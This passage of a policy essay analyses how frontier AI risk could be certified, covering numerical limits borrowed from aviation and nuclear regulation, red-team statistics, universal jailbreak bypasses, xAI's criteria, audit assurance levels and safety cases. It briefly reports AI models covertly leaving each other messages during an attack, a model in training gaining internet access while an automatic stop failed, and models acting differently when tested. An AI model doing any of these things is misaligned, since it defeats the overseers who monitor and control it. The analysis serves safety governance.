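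A large advantage of test scores is that another laboratory can run the same test and compare the results. Koessler and colleagues consider capability evaluations significantly less uncertain than risk estimates. A certified score would be easier to trust than a certified risk, but readers would have to work out for themselves what the score meant for public safety.

### Numerical limits in aviation

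The best-known numerical limit comes from civil aviation. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues take this figure from a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the arithmetic behind the one-in-a-billion limit. The safety objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. Campos and colleagues convert this limit for a single type of failure to one catastrophic event per 114,155 years of flying. For all the systems together, the objective is equivalent to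 less than one accident in about 1,140 years of continuous flight.

The FAA relies on more than the calculation. Its *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) describes a fail-safe approach that uses several design techniques, and warns that one technique alone is seldom adequate. The current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to show compliance, and manufacturers may propose others.

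The 2024 circular also exempts some equipment, including emergency lighting, from the probability analysis. The FAA explains that evacuations vary too much, and depend on too many factors, for anyone to determine the probability. For this equipment, it instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. AI misuse is more like an evacuation than a failing hydraulic pump, because it depends on what many people decide to do. Aviation is therefore a precedent both for setting a numerical limit and for omitting one where nobody can calculate the probability.

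### Nuclear power and British safety regulation

American nuclear regulators use a number for core damage, which is severe damage to a reactor's fuel that occurs before any harm to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy on safety goals set no figure for core damage. NRC (1997) recounts that one commissioner suggested 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year at the time, and that the commission's advisory committee proposed the same figure in 1987. In 2000 the commission declined to make preventing severe core damage a safety goal in its own right, leaving it a subsidiary objective.

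The core damage figure stands in for limits on deaths, which are harder to estimate. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, reports significant margins between these health limits and the figures for core damage and large releases of radiation. A similar stand-in for AI would be the probability that any attacker gets dangerous help, which is about 1 in 10 per year in the worked example. A certifier could check this probability without estimating how many of those attackers would kill people.

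However, NRC policy was to use the safety goals when writing or revising regulations, and "not to make specific licensing decisions", so individual plants never had to meet the core damage figure. By 1996 the advisory committee wanted the commission to derive guidelines for particular plants from the goals.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides risk into three bands. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites at risk of a major industrial accident, traces them to a 1992 document on nuclear power. Risks in the top band are unacceptable and those in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For the risk of a plant killing a member of the public, Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear regulator sets the upper boundary at 1 in 10,000 per year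 and the lower at 1 in a million. Between these, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics find this rule vague and say it can discourage useful innovation.

An AI certificate could use the same three bands but not the same figures, because those figures limit the risk to one person living near a plant. The model in the worked example has a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of contributing to a thousand deaths, or 0.1 expected deaths per year. Spread over eight billion people, this gives each person an annual risk of about 1 in 80 billion. That is 80,000 times lower than the "broadly acceptable" line, yet few people would call a 1-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a thousand deaths negligible.

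Regulators deal with this by setting separate limits on "societal risk", the chance that a single event kills many people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British commission treated 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, the same level as in the worked example. Swiss authorities set the limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion. A fair comparison would first require establishing what each limit covers, because a country has many tunnels while one model may serve the whole world. Even then, these industries have no single figure that an AI regulator could adopt.

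### Using a threshold to inform a release decision

Koessler and colleagues want developers and regulators to set risk thresholds, but would not let a risk estimate alone decide whether a developer may release a model. They recommend that developers use the risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, much as in the first section's invented example, and then base release decisions mainly on capability tests.

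Their main reason is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which are easy to defend when so much is uncertain. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

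Risk estimates would still have some direct influence. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the developer could be required to commission further tests from outsiders, or to notify its board or a regulator, either of which might have a veto. Estimates could have more influence as they became more reliable.

This is a good argument against making a certified number the only condition for release, but a weaker one against certificates in general, because a regulator could treat a certificate as one piece of evidence among several. The flexible approach also has a weakness. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that appears too lax based on its own estimates, if the capability is very beneficial or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. A company under commercial pressure will often find such reasons, so it should at least have to publish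 the estimate and its reasons for setting it aside.

### A statistical method for certification

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl propose giving the number a decisive role. They argue that governments require AI systems to have acceptable risk without defining it or providing a way to check it. They also doubt that ordinary benchmarks can fill this gap, citing research in which small changes to a prompt's form that preserved its meaning made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent.

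In the proposed procedure, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. Testers then measure the system's failure rate by sampling, without needing to see its internal workings.

For a network that recognises pedestrians, for example, a tester starts with a photograph that the network classifies correctly and makes many random variations of it, such as added glare or noise. For each variation, the tester records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even when such failures are too rare to appear in the sample. The tester repeats the process for many photographs, averages the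 results and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if this bound is below the authority's limit.

In an earlier test on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the method's estimates were within 1 percent of the exact answers and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. Levy and Perl also describe how a regulator could certify an automatic braking system to one failure in a billion hours by dividing that allowed failure rate among glare, lens damage and sensor noise. They present this as a proof of concept and report no measurements from a real system.

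The method assumes that failures come from random variation and that inputs stay within the agreed range. The samples must represent that range well, since they could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The scores must also fit the bell curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models' scores often don't when the variations are typing errors, in which case the formal guarantee no longer holds.

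They add that the estimates can still be accurate. In two comparisons on typing errors, the method estimated a language model's reliability at 94.44 and 93.94 percent; the true figures were 94.61 and 93.84 percent. These errors are small for a system that fails about 6 percent of the time, but 0.17 percentage points is 17 times the entire failure rate of the safeguards in the worked example. In the second comparison, the method also overstated the model's reliability, which is the dangerous kind of error for a certificate.

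The assumption that failures are random is an even bigger obstacle for general-purpose models. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks, but someone who wants a weapon searches for the one wording that works instead of typing random variations of a harmless question. Users can also ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, whereas a braking system has a fairly well-defined task. Even a perfect bound on harmful answers would cover only the middle factor of the worked example. The certifier would still have to estimate how many people try and how many of those who get help succeed.

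The method might suit a narrower component, such as a filter that separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, if the certificate covered only accidental errors. The two-stage structure is more widely useful because the authority has to publish its limit before anyone tests the system, and another tester can later repeat the sampling and overturn the certificate.

### Who may choose the limit

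No test can determine what p should be. Levy and Perl compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for faster travel. For AI, whoever sets the limit must decide how much scientific or economic benefit justifies a given chance of mass death, how much developers should have to spend to reduce that chance, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor.

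Koessler and colleagues found three ways in which regulators have chosen such limits. Some looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. A few compared costs and benefits systematically, notably in shipping, where regulators used aviation's acceptable ratio of risk to benefit and measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it may leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery, and it would favour the companies that charge the most.

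Developers know their models best, but they profit from a lax limit while other people bear most of the harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit. Campos and colleagues agree, and want regulators to use a democratic process. Until that happens, they want each developer to state its own limit, consult the public, and justify any major departure from the norms of other industries.

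British experience shows that a regulator can discuss such numbers openly. When HSE published its first account of tolerable nuclear risk in 1988, some people thought that discussion would only provoke objections. HSE replied that many people were already worried and ought to have an accurate account of the risks. It later consulted on extending the approach to other industries, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports more than 150 responses, most of them favourable. Many came from organisations answering for several interested parties, so this was more a consultation of specialists than a public vote. An AI regulator would find it harder to establish legitimacy, because an attack could happen anywhere in the world and most possible victims would have no say in the regulator's decision.

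Someone also has to divide the total acceptable risk among developers. If ten companies are each certified at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the combined risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 100 over a decade. Keeping the total at 1 in 10,000 per year would mean limiting each company to 1 in 100,000 and lowering that limit whenever another company entered the market. No developer can set its competitors' limits, so even one with excellent judgment and good intentions could not set p correctly on its own.

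## Whether the risk can be measured well enough to certify

Even with an agreed limit, a certifier would have to show that a particular model stays below it. The worked example multiplied 1,000 serious attempts a year by a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safeguards fail on a given attempt and a 1-in-1,000 chance that an assisted attempt ends in catastrophe. The safeguards' failure rate is the easiest of the three to measure, because testers can attack the same system repeatedly.

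### The rule of three

Suppose that red-teamers make n attempts to get dangerous help and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent (one result does not change the odds of another), the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n

The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, the certifier sets this expression equal to 5 percent. For small p it is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn must be about 3. This gives the "rule of three": after n clean trials, the certifier can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about

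3/n

The table shows how many clean trials it takes to support different claims. Each trial is assumed to take a skilled attacker a 40-hour week, because one attempt in the worked example means an attacker's whole effort.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Work, at 2,000 hours per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | About 1 person-year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 person-years |
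| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 person-years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 60,000 person-years |

If one attack succeeds, the certifier can still support a claim of 1 in 10,000, but needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

AI systems that play the attacker could make 30,000 attempts practical, but a person or program would then have to judge every result. If the grader misses half of the successful attacks, finding none in n attempts supports an upper limit of only 6/n on the success rate. And if the automated attackers keep varying the same fifty tricks, the certifier learns only about those tricks, however many attempts are made.

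### The 1993 results on software reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so seeing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

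Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. In one, engineers repair each bug they find, watch the failure rate fall, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

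The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure rates to get a very low estimate for the whole system. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If those failures are independent, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. If two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, the true rate is over 300 times higher, yet a year of testing would probably show no joint failures. In an experiment they cite, with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence predicted.

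AI developers also combine safeguards in layers, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and filtering answers. If each of these three layers misses 1 attack in 100, and they fail independently, 1 attack in a million gets through. But a request that disguises its purpose well may get past all three, so the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for t hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another t hours without failure. Someone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore observe a billion such hours first, or start with strong evidence from elsewhere. A bad repair can introduce a new fault, so the only way to gain confidence in a repaired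 system seems to be another long run without failure.

A good track record provides only limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer with ten safe releases would still face a 1-in-12 chance that the eleventh was unsafe. Combining a track record with clean tests improves the estimate, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the aircraft requirement. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for validating such extreme reliability in complex software.

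Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in 2011, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and found that faster computers had made very long test runs feasible. The doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment, and the method for deciding which outputs were correct, could be trusted. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testers can establish. How strong a claim can be depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

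That correction matters for AI, because a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is far easier to test than one in a billion. Thirty thousand trials are expensive but feasible, so sample size alone does not rule out a certificate for safeguards. The larger difficulty is that attacks are not independent, because attackers read about each other's methods and stop trying random approaches once somebody finds one that works.

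### One bypass that works for everyone

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that somebody discovers a bypass that defeats the safeguards for every user, and shares it. All 1,000 attempts that year then get the model's help, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in such a year is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63 percent

Multiplying by the 5 percent chance of a bypass gives an annual risk of about 3 percent, or roughly 300 times the original 1 in 10,000. The 30,000 clean trials may still have been sound, because the safeguards stopped almost everyone until somebody found the bypass. To keep the risk from bypasses alone within the limit, the annual chance of one appearing would have to be below about 1 in 6,300. A laboratory cannot establish a rate that low by waiting, because each model adds only one observation a year.

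The 5 percent figure is invented, and the assumption that the bypass stays open all year is pessimistic. If the developer closes it after a month, about 83 attempts benefit and the added risk falls to 0.4 percent, which is still 40 times the limit. If it is closed within a day, only about three attempts benefit, and the total risk is 2 to 3 in 10,000. A certifier would therefore learn more from timing the developer's response than from running another 30,000 trials. The certifier could give testers a working bypass, let them use it among ordinary customers, and measure how long the developer took to notice and repair it. This would not help with a model whose weights are public.

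### What capability tests leave out

The last number in the example, the chance that an assisted attempt ends in catastrophe, depends partly on what the model can do. Capability tests give only a lower bound on its abilities, but a certifier needs an upper bound, which is much harder to establish.

Testers may miss a capability because they ask in the wrong way. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on the prompt, the tools connected to the model and the other systems it interacts with. A more skilled user may succeed where the testers failed, and new tools or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can add abilities after release. Stelling and colleagues warn that even if the model stays the same, better supporting software or new forms of attack may require new safeguards.

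Results for one model can differ sharply between settings. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model complied with harmful chat requests at a rate of 0.00, rising to at most 0.02 when users tried to jailbreak it. On AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out harmful tasks with tools, the rate was 0.30. The two tests contain different requests, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. But a certificate based on the chat results would have been useless to anyone worried about harmful tasks carried out with tools. Because of rounding, a reported rate of 0.00 could be almost 1 in 200, nearly fifty times the failure rate in the worked example.

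A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test, as xAI (2025) acknowledged in its safety framework.

The size and difficulty of a test limit what it can show. Cybench, one of the tests xAI listed, has 40 professional-level hacking challenges. By the rule of three, a model that solved none of them could still solve up to about 7 percent of similar challenges. If it solved all 40, testers would know that it was very capable but not how much harder a challenge it could solve. Anthropic's models have largely reached that point on its quick biology tests.

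Even a precise test score leaves the probability of harm unknown. xAI's list of biology tests includes questions about practical virology, multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and laboratory instructions with a deliberate mistake for the model to find. None of them involves watching a person attempt the work. If a new model scores 60 percent where the last one scored 40, the chance that an attacker succeeds may have risen tenfold or not at all. If an attacker's main obstacle is getting the materials, for example, better answers would change little. To estimate that change, testers would have to compare people working with and without the model on harmless tasks that need the same skills, and someone would still have to judge how much harder the real project is.

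The calculation can also omit ways of causing harm that nobody has considered, even if the certifier measures every known one correctly. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

### xAI's numerical criteria

For a time, xAI had measurable conditions for releasing a model, which most developers lack. Its framework of 30 December 2025 set two, called risk acceptance criteria. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. According to the Future of Life Institute, both thresholds were already in the August 2025 version.

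Anyone with the questions and access to the system could check these criteria, but passing them provides very little information about risk. If safeguards failed in 1 attempt out of 20, the annual risk in the worked example would be about 5 percent, or 500 times the limit. The true risk could be higher, because xAI counted queries rather than attackers. If each rewording had an independent 5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried fourteen rewordings would have slightly better than even odds. The model might instead always refuse the same 95 percent of questions and always answer the rest, in which case the risk would depend on which questions it answers. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes xAI for not specifying whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks.

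The MASK criterion has an even weaker connection to harm. A model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass. xAI used the test because a tendency to deceive might make a model harder for people to control, but it did not explain why a rate just under 50 percent would be low enough to keep control secure. The Future of Life Institute found that neither of xAI's numbers was tied to a specific threat scenario or to particular safeguards.

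The numbers did make the company's decisions easier to criticise. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, it wrote that the MASK results posed no serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the criterion made no exception for a model's intended use.

The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 has neither number. xAI (2026) now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm, compare the results with "risk tiers", and add safety margins. The document does not give the tiers, the margins or any estimate. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. In principle this is better risk analysis than two benchmark scores, and it covers more dangers, such as using AI to manipulate people on a large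 scale. But outsiders can no longer point to a result of 1 in 15 and call it a breach.

### Training to the score

A certificate based on a test score would give developers a reason to raise the score in the easiest way. If the test consists of restricted questions, the easiest way is to train the model to refuse similar ones. The model may then refuse a question as the test words it but answer the same question in another form.

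A developer can cause this problem without intending to cheat. SecureBio and others helped xAI choose the narrow topics that its filters block, and SecureBio also helped write the questions that test the system. Using the same experts is reasonable, because few people have the necessary knowledge. But if they overlooked a dangerous topic when they chose what to block, they may also have overlooked it in the test, and the system would get an excellent score without blocking that topic.

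Repeated attempts weaken a certificate too. A system that fails 1 time in 10,000 has a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. If a developer submits twenty slightly different versions with that failure rate, and their results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. The certifier would have to count every submission, including those the developer withdrew, and write new questions for each one. It could also keep some questions secret and use attackers who had never worked with the developer. These precautions make the test harder to game, but they make it harder for outsiders to check the certifier.

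### Estimates with error ranges

Supporters of numerical certificates can accept most of these objections and still argue that a rough estimate is better than none. Where testing can't supply a number, they would ask experts. Koessler and colleagues suggest separate assessors for each stage of an attack. These assessors could each give a best guess and a range, then read each other's reasons and revise their figures. The organisers can also ask them questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how many of next month's red-teamers will succeed, and give more weight to the experts who do well.

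The worked example shows how wide the final range can be. Suppose its three numbers are best guesses, and for each one the experts are 90 percent sure that the truth lies within a factor of ten either way. That would be respectable precision for a quantity like the number of serious attackers. If the three errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and the 90 percent range for the annual risk runs from about 1 in 540,000 to 1 in 185.

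The best guess is still exactly 1 in 10,000, so a careless certifier might pass the model. But the average over the whole range is more than fifteen times higher, because the highest possible risks are much further above the best guess than the lowest are below it. If experts all rely on the same mistaken belief about attackers, their errors will not cancel and the range will be even wider. A certifier should therefore publish the range and compare its upper end, or at least the average, with the limit.

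The natural response is to use a wide safety margin. To be 95 percent sure of meeting the limit in this example, the developer would need its best estimate of the risk to be less than one-fiftieth of the limit. That is demanding, but a developer could achieve much of the reduction by vetting customers and withholding the most dangerous abilities.

A margin protects only against errors in the numbers it covers. Even if the safeguards stopped every ordinary attempt, the reusable bypass would still leave a 3 percent annual risk. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to expect such surprises in software. Engineers can make a physical structure stronger than it needs to be because they know which stresses it must withstand and it responds to them smoothly. But software tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so a filter that resists a hundred sophisticated attacks may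 fail on a simple one that nobody tried.

### Smaller claims for shorter periods

A certifier could instead certify limits on some parts of the calculation and state the rest as assumptions. It might certify that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attackers with a week to work and ordinary tools get past the safeguards, based on 3,000 trials in which none did, and that the developer closed planted bypasses within a day. A regulator could combine these findings with its own estimate of how many attackers exist. This is less than the public would like to know, but the certifier could defend each claim, and a later tester could refute any that were wrong.

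Monitoring after release shows what real attackers do, which no test can show as well. It can reveal that a risk is too high much faster than it can confirm that the risk is low enough. At 1,000 serious attempts a year, it would take thirty years without a success before the rule of three supported a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. But if an attacker succeeded within the first hundred attempts, the certifier would have good reason to suspend the certificate at once, because a system that met the limit would have at most a 1 percent chance of failing so early. The developer also has to notice the success. xAI said in its December framework that people mostly use AI in private, so the public cannot report abuse as they do on social media.

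A short validity period limits how long a mistaken certificate can do damage. In December 2025, xAI wrote that outside assessments placed its models below a human professional in offensive hacking, and it relied on basic refusals to prevent misuse. Six months later, xAI wrote in its new framework that frontier models with suitable software could already give attackers meaningful help with finding targets and developing exploits. The second statement covers the industry's models generally, so comparing the two does not directly measure xAI's progress. Still, a one-year certificate issued in December on the basis of those assessments would have had six months left when xAI published the new framework. xAI now plans a full assessment at least once a year, with smaller evaluations after events such as a model update or a serious incident. For cyber abilities, a certificate that lapsed after three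 or four months would suit the pace of change better.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Developers could collect some of the facts in dispute by recording every reusable bypass that anyone finds in a released model, with the date it began to work and the date they closed it. If such bypasses are common, pooling these records would soon show it, and the models concerned could not be certified as very low risk, whatever their test results. If bypasses are rare, proving it will take longer. Even sixty model-years without one would only just rule out the 5 percent annual chance in the example.

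Certifiers could also test their own predictions by publishing a limit on the failure rate before a release, then having new attackers with more time and better tools try to exceed it. If the limits held for ten or twenty models, certifiers would have a reason to trust their test methods. If attackers regularly found failure rates ten times the limit, regulators should stop accepting such claims, or multiply the certified limits by the certifiers' past error.

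The most useful evidence on the link between ability and harm would come from repeated trials of what people can accomplish with and without a model. Researchers could then test whether scores on the quick benchmarks predict the trial results. Separate expert panels could estimate the remaining steps from the same evidence. If their estimates of the annual risk usually fell within a factor of ten of each other, a regulator could set a margin around them, though agreement alone would not show that they were right. If one panel estimated 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, whether the model passed would depend on which panel was used.

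## Certifying the safety process instead of a number

A certifier who cannot measure a model's risk can still examine how the developer manages it. From records and interviews, the certifier can usually establish whether staff ran the promised tests and whether the people who approved the release saw the results beforehand. Supporters of certifying the process argue that outsiders can verify this much today, and that a careful organisation will also catch some dangers that nobody put into a risk estimate.

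### How regulators approve aircraft software

For decades, aviation regulators have approved software according to how rigorously engineers developed and checked it, because no manufacturer can test software for long enough to prove that it meets the regulators' limits on catastrophic failures.

The usual standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA completed in 2011. It has five levels, based on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. At Level A, where a failure could prevent a safe landing, engineers must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 of them. Level D, for minor effects, has 26 objectives, and Level E has none. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to any level.

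A good process does not prove that the product is safe. Following DO-178C mainly shows that the software does what its requirements specify, and the requirements may be wrong. The requirements for the Boeing 737 MAX allowed the software to push the nose down based on a single sensor. False sensor readings caused it to do so on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

AI developers also have less to trace. Engineers write flight software from requirements, but a model's behaviour emerges from training, and no particular lines of code make it refuse a dangerous request. Aviation regulators can compare their process with decades of flight records, while no such record yet connects a careful AI safety process with fewer disasters.

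### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for AI. Its contributors come from more than two dozen organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models themselves. The paper proposes that outside auditors with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence.

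Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess whole companies because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. The auditor may have chosen the best-behaved model. One of the models involved in the July attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI later found that the models responsible had been leaving each other messages since May, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. An auditor who looked only at OpenAI's public products would have had little chance of finding them.

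A finding can also go out of date when the developer loosens a filter or connects a new tool, even if the model stays the same. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat works through a long task with many tools. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model weights carelessly. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research from at least two frontier developers.

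The auditors would therefore examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. Computing power that the company cannot account for may indicate an undisclosed training run. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what that person stood to gain, helps an auditor decide how much to trust it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A high level does not mean a developer is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

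| Level | Access and duration | A conclusion it permits | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, including with safety filters off; some internal documents | Testers found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled testers would draw out; a gap between documents and practice; hidden models |
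| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; partial access to the model's internals; decision records, past incidents and interviews with staff in several departments | The auditor repeated the developer's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release gate | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and safety-related messages; authority to examine anything | The developer has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
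| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts what the company says, so a clean result means little more than that the auditor found no glaring problems. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could answer the last of the ten questions for a public gate, whether the developer followed its own rule, and the answer would cover only one release. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to exploit any gap.

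Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with early investment AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

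By December 2025, no outside assessment had exceeded AAL-1. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was one of the first to reach that level. Most other evaluators could only send queries to a model and read the answers.

The assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 include four months inside the company by Apollo Research, which is longer than a typical AAL-1 engagement. But they cover too little of the organisation to reach AAL-2, because the assessors have restricted access to messages and staff. Brundage and colleagues had expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026.

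Any of these conclusions can become outdated within weeks. The paper therefore recommends that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an assumption stops being true. They would review governance once or twice a year, examine each major training run or release as it happened, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily, such as filter settings.

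### A short safety case for a release

At AAL-2 and above, auditors would also check the developer's safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument an AI developer can make: that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model can be trusted despite its abilities, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

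In an invented example that uses the numbers from earlier sections, a model could help with a biological attack, so its developer relies on control measures. The case's top claim is that customers' use of the model adds at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Five sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Vetting keeps serious attempts to 100 a year | Records of rejected customers; government estimates of the number of attackers |
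| At most 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards | 30,000 attacks by red-teamers, none successful |
| At most 1 assisted attempt in 1,000 ends in catastrophe | Trials of people working with and without the model; expert estimates for the remaining steps |
| The chance that somebody finds a bypass that works for every customer is at most 5 percent a year | Records of bypasses in earlier models |
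| The developer closes any such bypass within a day | Ten drills with planted bypasses, all closed in time |

The first three sub-claims give an ordinary risk of 1 in 100,000. A bypass that stays open for a day would help about 0.27 attempts on average. After allowing for the 5 percent chance that a bypass appears, this adds roughly 1.4 in 100,000. The total is about 1 in 42,000, comfortably within the limit.

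A reviewer looks for the sub-claim that has the weakest evidence and would do the most damage if wrong. Here that is probably the last one. The total exceeds the limit if a bypass stays open for more than about six and a half days, and only ten successful drills leave it plausible that one bypass in four would not be repaired quickly. If those stayed open for a month, the annual risk would be about 1.2 in 10,000, just over the limit, so the reviewer should reject the case as it stands. With ten more successful drills, the plausible share of slow repairs would fall to about one in seven, and the case would pass.

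The reviewer would also check whether the drills resembled real emergencies. When an OpenAI model in training got internet access on 20 September 2026, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand. A developer could have had excellent evidence that it would detect such an event, with almost no evidence that it could stop it.

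Then the reviewer would look for missing sub-claims. This case covers only customers, so the developer would need a separate one for theft of the weights. Some omissions are harder to notice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests before partly restoring it. A safety case based on the earlier tests could have reached the wrong conclusion even if all its evidence was accurate.

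### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training. In August 2026, while its largest training run was on hold, it did smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour and test the safeguards, according to Help Net Security. In guidelines published on 28 September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

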